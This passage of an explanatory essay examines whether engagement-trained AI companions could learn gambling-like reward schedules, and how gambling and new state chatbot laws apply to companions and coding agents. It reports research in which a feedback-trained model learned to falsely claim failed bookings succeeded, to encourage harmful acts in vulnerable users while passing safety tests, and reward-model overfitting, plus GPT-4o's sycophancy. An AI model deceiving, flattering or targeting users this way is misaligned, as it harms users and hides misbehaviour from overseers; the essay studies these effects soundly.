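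Here π is the policy, eₜ is a user's engagement on day t, and E is the average over users and the model's random choices. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later engagement. Only today's engagement counts at γ = 0, while at γ = 0.9 a visit a week from now counts about 48% as much as a visit today.

A company can't optimize a model for this score directly, because no formula links a small change in the model's weights to how often people open an app. Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's character chatbots, compare the task to climbing a mountain whose terrain is unknown. They collect conversations from the current model, train reward models to estimate which replies are more engaging, and adjust the chat model slightly to favor such replies. Then they release the new version and repeat the process.

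Warmth, praise and reward schedules affect the score only through what people do in response, because the formula has no terms for them. A policy that withholds affection therefore scores higher if withholding brings people back and lower if it drives them away.

### Two policies

Suppose a company compares two versions of an AI companion. Policy A is warm on every turn, and 80% of its users return each day. Policy B is warm on only half the turns and, by assumption, 85% of its users return. Anyone who misses a day never comes back. If r is the daily return rate, the expected number of active days, including the first, is

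1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

That gives 5 active days for A and 6.7 for B, a third more, although the return rates differ by only five percentage points. Training for retention would therefore favour B, even though nobody designed or considered a schedule. If the rates were swapped, the same objective would favour A.

The result also depends on what the company counts. Suppose each user sends ten messages a day and gives a thumbs-up to every warm reply.

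| What the company counts | Policy A | Policy B | Favoured policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval per reply | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Expected active days | 5 | 6.7 | B |
| Total approvals before the user leaves | 50 | 33 | A |
| Expected active days, with return rates swapped | 6.7 | 5 | A |

Training on approval of single replies favours constant praise, while training on long-run retention can favour withholding praise, depending on how people respond. But a long horizon isn't enough by itself to favour withholding. Training on total approvals would still favour A, because five days with ten warm replies each give 50 approvals, while B's 6.7 days with five each give about 33. B would collect more approvals than A only if its return rate were above 90%.

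Policy B also isn't necessarily a variable-ratio schedule, since its warm and cool replies could strictly alternate. The objective would favour a random pattern only if people returned to it more often than to the alternating one, and the laboratory evidence that unpredictability has any added effect is mixed. But a random pattern is easier for a language model to produce, because strict alternation requires it to keep track of its previous replies. If withholding warmth did bring people back, training would probably produce an unpredictable version first.

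### How a model could learn to withhold

Training can arrive at policy B only if a cool reply on Monday gets some of the credit for a visit on Tuesday. Meta's method didn't account for such delayed effects. Nie and colleagues used fixed conversation histories and optimized only the final reply to each. If the reward model scores a warm reply above a cool one in every history, this training makes warm replies more likely everywhere.

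Some cool replies would survive, because developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. In the simplest case, the best policy under such a penalty is

π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × e^(score/β),

where π₀ is the earlier model and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model is equally likely to write a warm or a cool reply, and the warm one scores one point higher. With β at 0.5, the trained model is warm 88% of the time, and with β at 0.2, more than 99% of the time. Harder training on single replies therefore moves the companion towards continuous reinforcement. A user might experience the remaining cool replies as unpredictable, but they are left over from the old model, and the training reward doesn't favour them.

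Training on single replies could still teach a model to withhold rewards from users if the score reflected users' later behaviour. Han and colleagues, who trained a Meta model on heart reactions, list next-day return as another signal a company could use. Suppose users tire of compliments after nine in a row and become less likely to return. A reward model that predicted next-day return from the conversation so far could learn to give the tenth compliment a low score, and the chatbot would learn to skip it. This would work only if the reward model could predict return visits fairly accurately, which is difficult.

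A/B tests compare whole models, so nobody has to know which reply brought a user back. In a seven-day test of the two policies, the average user of A would be active on 3.95 days and the average user of B on 4.53, a lift of about 15%. That is well above the largest lift in engagement breadth that Meta reported, so a test on the scale of Meta's would probably detect the difference. But a company can only use an A/B test to choose among versions it has already built, so it would first have to produce a model that is warm half the time, perhaps by accident.

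### Training on approval

The evidence about approval signals is better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight the training reward gave to predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

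The middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the version that weighted them most heavily received 28% more. Users leave a heart on only about one message in 1,000, so even the larger increase amounts to roughly one extra heart per 3,600 messages. When the researchers read the replies, the most visible difference was a more positive and bubbly tone.

Helpfulness scores also fell as the weight on hearts rose, and both heart-trained versions scored lower on safety. One likely reason is that people rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals.

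When training put too much weight on hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a chat warmly, and the model had learned to write goodbyes that prompt one. De Freitas and colleagues found that some companion apps do nearly the opposite and plead with users who try to leave. The choice of signal could matter a great deal, because training on whether the user sends another message should discourage farewells.

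Meta's character chatbots provide another example of training too hard on a proxy. According to Nie and colleagues, the reward model scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, engagement breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that the model had overfitted, learning quirks of the reward model that didn't carry over to actual use. They now aim for a rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. A model trained on predicted engagement can therefore become less engaging, and odd patterns in its replies may come from errors in the prediction rather than from what keeps people engaged.

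### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is the best-known case of approval training going wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained more fully that a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The chatbot's memory of past conversations also seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases.

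OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the release, and its other evaluations generally looked good. After the release, when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated found that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. One of those was the March version that OpenAI had just restored, so the rollback removed only part of the problem.

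*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites this episode as evidence that optimizing engagement metrics can worsen sycophancy. That is a little loose, because the training signal OpenAI identified was ratings of individual replies, which measure approval. Return visits mattered later, when the company chose which version to release. The distinction matters for the gambling analogy because training on approval would make praise more frequent, the reverse of an intermittent schedule.

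User signals were important to GPT-4o before the April update too. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that the model owed much of its popularity to head-to-head comparisons, in which ChatGPT showed people two responses and recorded which they preferred, millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily on these comparisons did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because users liked the results.

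The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced unprecedented competition and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues write that this approach had significantly raised the number of daily active users, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the approach's worst effects.

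OpenAI's spokesperson called the aim "healthy engagement" and said that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is a reasonable argument for a tool people use at work, but the company can't tell from return visits whether people find ChatGPT useful or are dependent on it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

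These reports show that OpenAI has trained on user preferences and chosen a model partly for how often users returned to it, but not that it has trained directly on return visits, the method most likely to produce policy B.

### Targeting vulnerable users

Averages can hide what a model does to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to simulated users again, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

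The experiment covered four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted approval for them.

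The model learned to encourage harmful plans even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded such replies. It recognised these users from background details suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

A retention objective might produce targeted withholding in the same way. Suppose 98% of users return more often to a companion that is consistently warm, and 2% to one that is warm only intermittently. A model that had to treat everyone alike would score better by being consistently warm. A model that could tell the groups apart would score higher still by being intermittent with the 2%. This is an extrapolation, because Williams and colleagues observed targeted encouragement, not withholding. But it means that a companion's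 average behaviour might be a poor guide to the reward schedule a particular user faces.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm, first by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This didn't help much even when the examples made up 75% of the data, though the resulting models looked better on safety tests. Next, they had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

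Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and sometimes it backfired. In the booking setting, a filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

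The main weakness of the experiments is that they used simulated users, which the researchers had set up to reward harmful replies. The results therefore show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how much of that feedback real users give. The same behaviours emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they weren't peculiar to one small Llama model.

### Which policy brings people back?

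Whether a retention objective favours constant or intermittent warmth depends on how real people respond, and there is a little evidence on this. In OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025, users were more likely to return daily to the version that staff considered too eager to validate them. This seems to favour policy A, but the update also included changes to memory and more recent data, and either could have brought people back.

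Older results from Chai Research are more detailed. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models, each of which chose the best of four drafts from the same chatbot. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. None was trained on retention, but the researchers measured it by following new users for 30 days.

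| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model, and the retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way. The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. A company can therefore get quite different products from two engagement signals that sound alike, and longer conversations don't necessarily mean that users will come back.

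The results also suggest that people returned because the chatbot gave fewer bad replies, not because it gave occasional brilliant ones. Users usually ask for a new reply because they dislike the old one, and aiming to avoid such requests raised retention twice as much as aiming to keep the conversation going. In a separate test, Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on star ratings. Aiming for at least two stars out of four lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and aiming for at least three by 9.8%. Aiming for all four made no reliable difference (1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points).

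When the researchers added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A delay isn't the same as an uncertain reward, but if frustration kept people talking, the delays would have made conversations longer.

Choosing the best of several drafts also makes rewards more regular. If each draft independently has a 30% chance of pleasing the user, a chatbot that always picks the best of four drafts pleases the user on 76% of turns (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for one that sends its first draft. Chai's reward models were far from perfect, but selecting drafts with them still makes reinforcement less intermittent.

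All this favours policy A, with one reservation. Chai used a small, early language model that often wrote poor replies, so it had a lot to gain from avoiding them. Current models write fewer poor replies, so the rare exceptional reply may matter more. Still, the accounts of dependence that Shen and colleagues collected fit A better than B.

OpenAI's planned remedy for sycophancy makes the question more pressing. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which means raising γ in the formula. This makes sense as a response to flattery, since a compliment that pleases someone today may annoy them next week. But OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure satisfaction. If it used return visits, the new objective would favour whatever brings people back rather than constant praise.

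### Variety and surprise

Meta's recent work shows why it can be hard to predict the reward schedule from the training method. Nie and colleagues chose training prompts on which the model's replies scored poorly or varied widely in quality. Improving those replies should make their quality more consistent. Meta also worked to keep replies from becoming monotonous. Annotators flagged phrases that recurred across replies or conversations, and the team tracked how often those phrases appeared. The goal appears to be a chatbot whose replies differ in content but are reliably good, which is not an intermittent reward.

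Unprompted pictures come closer to a variable reward. Meta trained its characters to send them when the model predicts that an image would enrich the conversation. The user gets a pleasant extra after an unpredictable number of messages. The model learned when to send it from training data, whereas a designer schedules a login bonus.

The timing isn't meant to be random, though. Several annotators judged whether each moment suited a picture, and Meta kept only the examples on which they largely agreed. A character describing its garden, for example, might send a photo of the roses. Nie and colleagues report that image generation as a whole contributed significantly to engagement, but that doesn't show whether the unpredictability played any part.

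### Training over longer periods

Most published training experiments are too short to reveal a reward schedule, which emerges only over time. Williams and colleagues used conversations of one or two exchanges for their main results. They also tried optimizing over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to their method and expect manipulation to become more effective as techniques for long-horizon training improve. Han and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both scored individual replies, and Chai didn't change its chatbot's weights.

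None of these studies reports a variable schedule of user rewards emerging from training, and none was designed to look for one. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on approval of each reply and the other on whether users returned over several weeks. Researchers could then compare how often and how predictably each copy gave users something they valued.

Simulated users would make such a test cheap, but the programmer would have to decide in advance how they react when a companion becomes less warm. If the programmer assumes that they return more often, policy B will score higher, as it does in the arithmetic. The test could still show whether a training algorithm can find an intermittent schedule, which isn't obvious given the trouble Williams and colleagues had with ten steps. Testing whether real people would spend more time with a companion that follows such a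 schedule would take at least several weeks for each round of training, and would expose some of them to a companion that may learn to exploit them.

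## Would an AI companion or agent count as gambling today?

Most AI companions and agents would not count as gambling under current law. The most likely exceptions are companion apps that sell random draws or let people win more of a paid service by chance. A coding agent that charges for each attempt works more like a slot machine than any of these apps, but its customers are paying for work, and gambling law mostly does not cover ordinary purchases.

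This table simplifies the four products. None of the loot box and casino rulings concerned a chatbot, so the answers rest on the wording of statutes and are less certain than they look in a table. Washington State represents the broad American definitions because the right to more of a service can count as a prize there.

| Product | Consideration | Chance | Prize | Britain | Washington State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
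| Flat-fee companion with changeable affection | Weak: the fee buys access | Random wording, but no game | Fails | Not gambling | Not gambling |
| Companion selling random gifts or cards | Met | Met | Depends on resale and on what the item unlocks | Not gaming unless users can cash out; possibly a lottery | Possible if items extend a paid service |
| Companion charging credits per message or new reply | Met | Random wording, but no game | Fails: the reply is what the user bought | Not gambling | Not gambling unless users can win credits |
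| Coding agent charging per attempt | Met | Partly random, but no game | Arguably met: working code has value | Not gambling | Probably not gambling |

### A flat fee and changeable affection

Suppose someone pays $15 a month for a companion that is affectionate on some days and cool on others. The fee stays the same whatever the companion writes, so the user isn't staking it on a warm reply. British gaming law doesn't require a stake, but it does require a game of chance and a prize of money or money's worth, and a private chat that sometimes includes a compliment has neither.

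Washington's wider definition makes little difference. The state's gambling statute, *Chapter 9.46 RCW* (Washington State Legislature, 2023), requires "an agreement or understanding" that someone will receive something of value if a certain outcome occurs. A companion's maker doesn't usually promise affection on those terms. The affection is also part of a service the user has already bought, whereas the chips in *Kater* let players continue without paying again.

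With a free companion, the only possible stake is the user's time or data. Curatola writes that most US jurisdictions look for something of monetary value, but a minority use a test from contract law, under which a benefit to one side or a detriment to the other is enough. An hour of conversation that the company can use for training might meet that test, but there would still be no prize.

The analysis would change if chance decided who got a feature that other users pay for. Relationship levels in Linky, Paradot and Replika can unlock features, but a level that rises with use doesn't depend on chance. If users could instead spend currency on a random chance of unlocking a week of paid voice calls, Washington could treat the calls as a service extended without charge.

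### Random gifts and character cards

Linky's card draws come much closer to the legal definitions, because the user pays and software picks the card at random. The user pays in currency that the app sells, which matters in some American states. According to Curatola, most jurisdictions would require the user to pay for the draw with real money. The Ninth Circuit's approach in *Kater* also covers virtual currency bought with real money, and the contract-law approach could include currency that users earn in the app. A user who draws cards only with Linky's free daily currency would therefore have a weaker claim than one who bought a bundle.

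Valve's argument that a buyer who always receives an item risks nothing would apply to cards too. Courts have seldom ruled on this argument, but the decisions Curatola collects go against it. New Mexico's supreme court held in 1926 that a guaranteed prize doesn't eliminate the element of chance or risk. A federal appeals court and the supreme courts of North Dakota, Wyoming and Nebraska have reasoned similarly, though none of these cases concerned loot boxes.

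In Britain, a card locked to one account probably isn't money's worth, so selling it at random isn't gaming. The lottery rules are less favourable to the app, because a lottery prize can be an article or a service. The *Gambling Act 2005* also treats a price for goods or services as payment to enter a lottery if the price reflects the chance to take part. An app that added a weekly draw and raised its subscription from £10 to £12 would therefore be charging for entry. The main difficulty for a regulator is that everyone who pays gets a card, so it would have to argue that only some cards are prizes.

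Curatola reads *Kater* to mean that virtual items from loot boxes probably count as prizes in Washington. That conclusion seems hasty for a card that is only a picture, since its owner can't use it to get more of anything. A card that unlocked a paid character would be more like the casino chips in *Kater*.

Linky's slot-machine mini-games could be closer still, depending on what they cost to play and what users can win. Rauh and colleagues found that in-app currency can buy more or better AI-generated content. If users can stake purchased currency on a mini-game and win more of it, a winner gets extra entertainment without paying again and is in nearly the same position as the players in *Kater*.

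Such games might also fall under the new dual-currency laws. Suppose a companion app sold gems and added "free" bonus coins that worked only in its slot game. The slot game and the two currencies would match California's ban, though it is less clear whether extra messages or pictures would count as a prize.

### Credits for messages and new replies

Some AI companions could charge for each message or each regenerated reply. The user would then pay every time for an uncertain result, so payment would be easy to prove. But the user has bought a reply and receives one. An unusually good reply is a better version of the purchase, just as one haircut can be better than another at the same price. It has no cash value, which matters under British law, and it isn't credit towards anything else, which matters under Washington law.

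A small change to the product, such as adding a random bonus of credits, could alter the result. Suppose each press costs 10 credits and has a 1-in-20 chance of winning 100. Over 20 presses, the user spends 200 credits and wins back 100 on average, enough for ten more replies. Under Washington law, those credits might well count as a prize, because they extend use of the service much as the chips in *Kater* extended play. A court would still have to find that pressing the button was a game or gaming scheme, but the random bonus makes that easier to argue.

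The result would probably be the opposite under British law, because credits that users can't cash out aren't money's worth. The *Gambling Act 2005* defines a prize more widely for gaming machines, to include any "article, right or service won", but it expressly excludes a chance to play the machine again. An app on an ordinary phone probably isn't a gaming machine either. The free turns that create the legal risk in Washington would matter much less in Britain.

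### A coding agent that charges for each attempt

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. Each attempt costs $3 and has a 0.4 probability of success, regardless of what happened before. If N is the number of attempts needed and p the chance of success, then

P(N = n) = (1 − p)^(n−1) × p, and E[N] = 1/p.

A user needs 2.5 attempts on average to succeed, at a total cost of $7.50. Four users in ten pay only $3, but about 13% need five or more attempts (0.6 to the power 4) and pay at least $15. About 1% need ten or more and pay at least $30. Each attempt has the same chance of success (a random-ratio schedule), so a user who has just paid for four failures should still expect to spend another $7.50.

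The agent meets the payment element, and its output is more likely than a companion's to count as a prize because a working program may be worth thousands of dollars, while a warm message has no market price. The program could count as money's worth under British law and as property under Washington law.

Fixing a bug doesn't meet the British definition of gaming, because the Act accepts any element of chance but only in a game, and fixing a bug isn't a game in the ordinary sense. A minister could declare it a game by regulation, though it is hard to see why one would. It also wouldn't be a lottery if the user's skill affects the result enough. The Gambling Commission explains that a lottery must allocate its prizes entirely by chance, and that a scheme with a sufficiently demanding test of skill doesn't qualify.

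An agent comes closer to meeting Washington's definitions. A contest of chance there can involve skill, as long as the outcome depends "in a material degree" on chance. The state also defines a gambling device to include any mechanism that, when someone pays to operate it, "does not return the same value or thing of value for the same consideration". An agent fits that wording if it produces a working fix for one $3 payment and useless code for the next. A coin-operated telescope also fits, because the same coin buys a worse view on a foggy day, which suggests that a court wouldn't apply the wording literally.

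The statute's definition of gambling also excludes "bona fide business transactions valid under the law of contracts", which should cover paying for software work. But the separate definition of a gambling device doesn't contain this exclusion, and courts must interpret the statute liberally in order to control gambling. A plaintiff could use these two points to argue that the statute applies, but would probably lose.

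Utah's definition is broad in a different way, because the part Curatola quotes doesn't mention a game. It covers "risking anything of value for a return" when the return depends on chance and the parties have agreed that someone will receive something of value. That could describe the $3 attempt and much ordinary commerce, unless a business exemption applies. Some of the new chatbot laws exclude productivity tools, so a coding agent would probably fall outside those laws too.

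### How the agent differs from a slot machine

The developer can use the agent's output outside the product. If a fix is worth V dollars to the developer, each attempt has an expected gain of 0.4V − 3 dollars, which is positive whenever the fix is worth more than $7.50. For a fix that saves $50 of work, the expected gain is $17. A player on a slot machine with a 95% return loses five cents per dollar on average, however long they play. Paying again after a failure can therefore be sensible with an agent, although the payment records for the agent and the slot machine might look identical.

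People mostly give practical reasons for using coding agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey in which half the respondents used agents daily, 80.3% said they most often used them to finish tasks faster and 63.5% to hand off tedious or repetitive work. These reasons are self-reported, and someone with a practical purpose can still find it hard to stop. But they do show that daily use is a poor sign of compulsion for a product people use at work.

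Unlike a slot player, a user can also improve the odds through skill. If a clearer description of the bug raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, the average cost falls from $7.50 to $4.29, and fewer than 1% of users need a fifth attempt. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, reports that they direct agents closely instead of trusting the output.

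Failures with an agent are informative too, because attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the agent can never fix 20% of bugs and has a 50% chance per attempt with the rest. The first attempt still succeeds 40% of the time. But after four failures, there is an 80% chance that the bug is one the agent can't fix, and the next attempt has only a 10% chance of success. The fix would then have to be worth at least $30 for another $3 attempt to be worthwhile on its own. Four failures therefore give the developer a reason to stop that four losses don't give a slot player.

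A developer who believes every attempt has a 40% chance of success will keep paying the seller to retry a hopeless task. An agent that reported when it was stuck would prevent some of that spending.

Pricing determines whether the seller benefits from failure. If customers keep paying until the task is solved, a seller that charges $3 per attempt earns $7.50 per solved task at a 40% success rate, but only $3.75 at 80%. Customers can give up or change supplier, which limits how much the seller gains from failure. With a flat monthly fee, each extra attempt uses computing power without adding revenue, so the seller has a reason to make the agent succeed sooner. Charging $7.50 only for a solved task would bring in the same average revenue as charging $3 per attempt at a 40% success rate, but the seller would bear the risk of failure instead of the customer.

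However, many subscriptions aren't entirely flat-rate. Ward (2026), in *The wait-gate has a paid skip*, compares running several agents at once to the game Farmville, in which players tend crops and come back to harvest them. After reaching a session limit, Ward had to wait four hours or pay to continue. Failed attempts count toward such limits, so they can still lead to extra sales. The wait is predictable, which makes it closer to the timers in mobile games than to a slot machine's payouts.

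### Comparisons with gambling and evidence of compulsion

Several writers have compared coding agents to slot machines. Thomas (2026) makes the fullest comparison in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, which is about producing large amounts of AI-written code, often without intending to read it. Thomas borrows the term "dark flow" from gambling research, where it means an absorbed state that feels like productive concentration but doesn't depend on skill or give clear signs of progress.

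Thomas likens faulty code to a loss disguised as a win. The agent produces hundreds of lines and the project seems to advance, but the developer may discover weeks later that the program has hidden bugs or is too complex to change. This is worse than the slot machine's version in one respect, because a slot player can immediately compare the payout with the stake. But a developer can run tests to check the code, roughly as an online slot player in Britain can check the net position that the game must display.

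Thomas's other main parallel is a false sense of control. In laboratory work, Clark and colleagues found that near misses increased people's desire to continue only when they had made the choice themselves. Developers write their own prompts, so a program that almost works might make them want to continue too. But unlike a gambler who sees a jackpot symbol stop just above the pay line, developers have partly real control, because an error message can show them what to change next.

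Thomas also cites a study by the evaluation group METR in which developers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had worked 19% slower. The study tested tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The misjudgement is more relevant, because people who can't tell whether a tool is helping may keep using it for the feeling of progress. But METR measured speed and didn't test for compulsion.

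Most accounts of compulsive use are personal. Thomas quotes the software developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months prompting Claude excessively, lost sleep, and built many tools he barely used. Unused code has little value outside the product, so in such a case the first difference from a slot machine largely disappears. Jiralerspong (2026), in *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)*, describes becoming a "slopaholic" and offers advice on recovery. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* warns that coding with language models combines a variable reward schedule with people's tendency to treat the model as if it has intentions, and adds that those who think they are too clever for conditioning make the best addicts. These accounts show that some capable developers recognise the pattern in themselves, but not how many do.

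There is very little systematic data on addiction to AI. The most direct evidence is *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers who use language models. Many respondents reported behaviours related to time spent, difficulty cutting down, or emotional reactions to losing access. But their descriptions of everyday work rarely involved loss of control or serious disruption, and the study concludes that the evidence for addiction is limited. The difference is hard to interpret, because survey questions about cutting down may pick up ordinary reliance on a useful tool, while people describing their jobs may leave out late-night use.

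There is also little evidence that agents reward people on a slot machine's schedule. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed practitioners' accounts and coded 132 descriptions of the experience. Of these, 64% described quick success and flow, 13% described repeated struggles with prompts, and 11% described code breaking down or projects that people abandoned. If these descriptions are typical, agents would reward people often and fail occasionally, which is closer to continuous reinforcement than to a slot machine's rare wins. But people may prefer to write about their successes, and the review counted descriptions of experiences, not attempts. The 0.4 success rate in the calculation is also only an illustration, and today's agents would do much better on many tasks and worse on the hardest.

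### The products nearest the line

Of the products examined here, Linky comes closest to the legal definition of gambling. It sells random draws and has slot-machine games, and users can spend its currency within the service. Letting users sell rare cards for cash would bring it much closer in Britain, while in Washington a mini-game that paid out in the currency users buy might be enough. Replika and Paradot also have in-app currencies, but their daily gifts and relationship levels don't involve a paid random draw. Nomi is further away because it has no games, levels or shop, though its characters may be just as affectionate.

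Coding agents that charge by use resemble slot machines more in how they feel than in how the law treats them. Washington law would treat an agent differently if it sold a $3 chance to win $30 of agent credits, even if the code it wrote was useful.

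## How do the new chatbot laws define a forbidden reward?

Gambling law doesn't cover most AI companions, so limits on their rewards come mainly from new state chatbot laws, which take at least three approaches. Idaho, Iowa and Colorado prohibit giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. Oregon's law also covers affirmations and applies whether or not the schedule is predictable. Washington's law restricts particular techniques, such as excessive praise, regardless of schedule. All five provisions protect only minors and take effect in 2027.

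### California's deleted clause

The variable-reward test first came close to becoming law in California. As of July 2025, the bill SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The two phrases correspond to variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules, and the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), described them as a "variable reinforcement schedule". A New York bill from the same year, A6767, used similar wording, according to *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank.

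The California clause protected adults as well as children and didn't require proof of intent. It also seems to have covered expressions of affection. In its analysis, *SB 243* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that companies would have to avoid giving "rewards or emotional cues" unpredictably, and used unsolicited messages such as "I miss you" as an example.

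A second part of the clause would have stopped chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Read literally, this could cover almost any friendly chatbot, because a question like "How did the interview go?" encourages a response.

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, cited experts who consider companion chatbots "uniquely addictive", especially for children. He also cited a Florida teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. That death is a strong reason to require a suicide protocol, as the bill also did, but it provides little evidence about reward schedules.

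Amendments dated September 4, 2025, removed the reward clause. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 six days later, and the governor signed it on October 13, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) notes that the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill but doesn't explain why the clause was removed.

The legislature's other records don't explain it either. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 243* (2025), lists several recent changes, such as fewer notifications and the end of outside audits, but doesn't mention rewards. It quotes a letter from the Tech Oversight Project, which withdrew its support over four of the amendments, none of which involved the reward clause. The industry groups' published objections focused on the definition of a companion chatbot, audits and private lawsuits. The Electronic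 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the clearest objection to the reward clause, which it considered an unjustified restriction on speech.

Supporters of the revised bill called it a compromise between technical feasibility and meaningful protection, according to The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots*. The head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media told reporters that the law was "heavily watered down" after pressure from large technology companies, Newsday reported. Both may be right about the bill as a whole, and the clause's second part would have been easy to object to because it was so broad.

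California returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 1119, which became law in September, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take measures by July 2027 to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. A response is sycophantic if it validates the user's preferences or desires and its primary purpose or effect is to optimize engagement. It is excessively sycophantic if it is also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The definition doesn't depend on a reward schedule, so constant praise could meet it as easily as occasional praise.

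### Points at unpredictable intervals

The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) prohibits giving a minor "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to encourage more engagement. The Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services*, enacted in May 2026, and Colorado's HB26-1263 use almost the same words. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), an official summary of the Colorado act, doesn't mention unpredictability, so a company that read only the summary might think the state had banned every reward meant to encourage engagement.

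This wording is narrower than California's deleted clause because it protects only minors, requires intent, and replaces "rewards" with "points or similar rewards". The last change matters most for AI companions. Courts often interpret a general term in light of the example beside it, and a badge or a virtual coin is much more like a point than a compliment is. A company would therefore have a good argument that affection isn't covered, even when it is given unpredictably.

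The 2026 laws also dropped the phrase about an inconsistent number of actions, so a company might argue that points awarded after a random number of messages fall outside the ban. That argument is weak, because a user who can't predict how many messages it will take to earn a reward also can't predict when the reward will arrive.

A daily mystery box is harder to classify. Suppose a companion app gives each user one card a day, and 5% of the cards are rare. The cards arrive on a predictable schedule, but a rare one takes 20 days on average, and about 36% of users will still have none after 20 days (0.95 to the power 20). Whether the box is legal depends on whether "reward" means any card or only a rare one. A chatbot company could therefore defend itself with Valve's argument that everyone who opens a loot box receives something.

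Other states may have the same clause. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) says Idaho's act closely follows Nebraska's, which suggests that Nebraska has it too. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) also lists laws in Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, New York and Rhode Island. Eichen and Leong (2026) find the state laws more alike than different, but California's first law has much of the common structure without a reward clause, so a company has to check each statute separately.

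### Rewards or affirmations on any schedule

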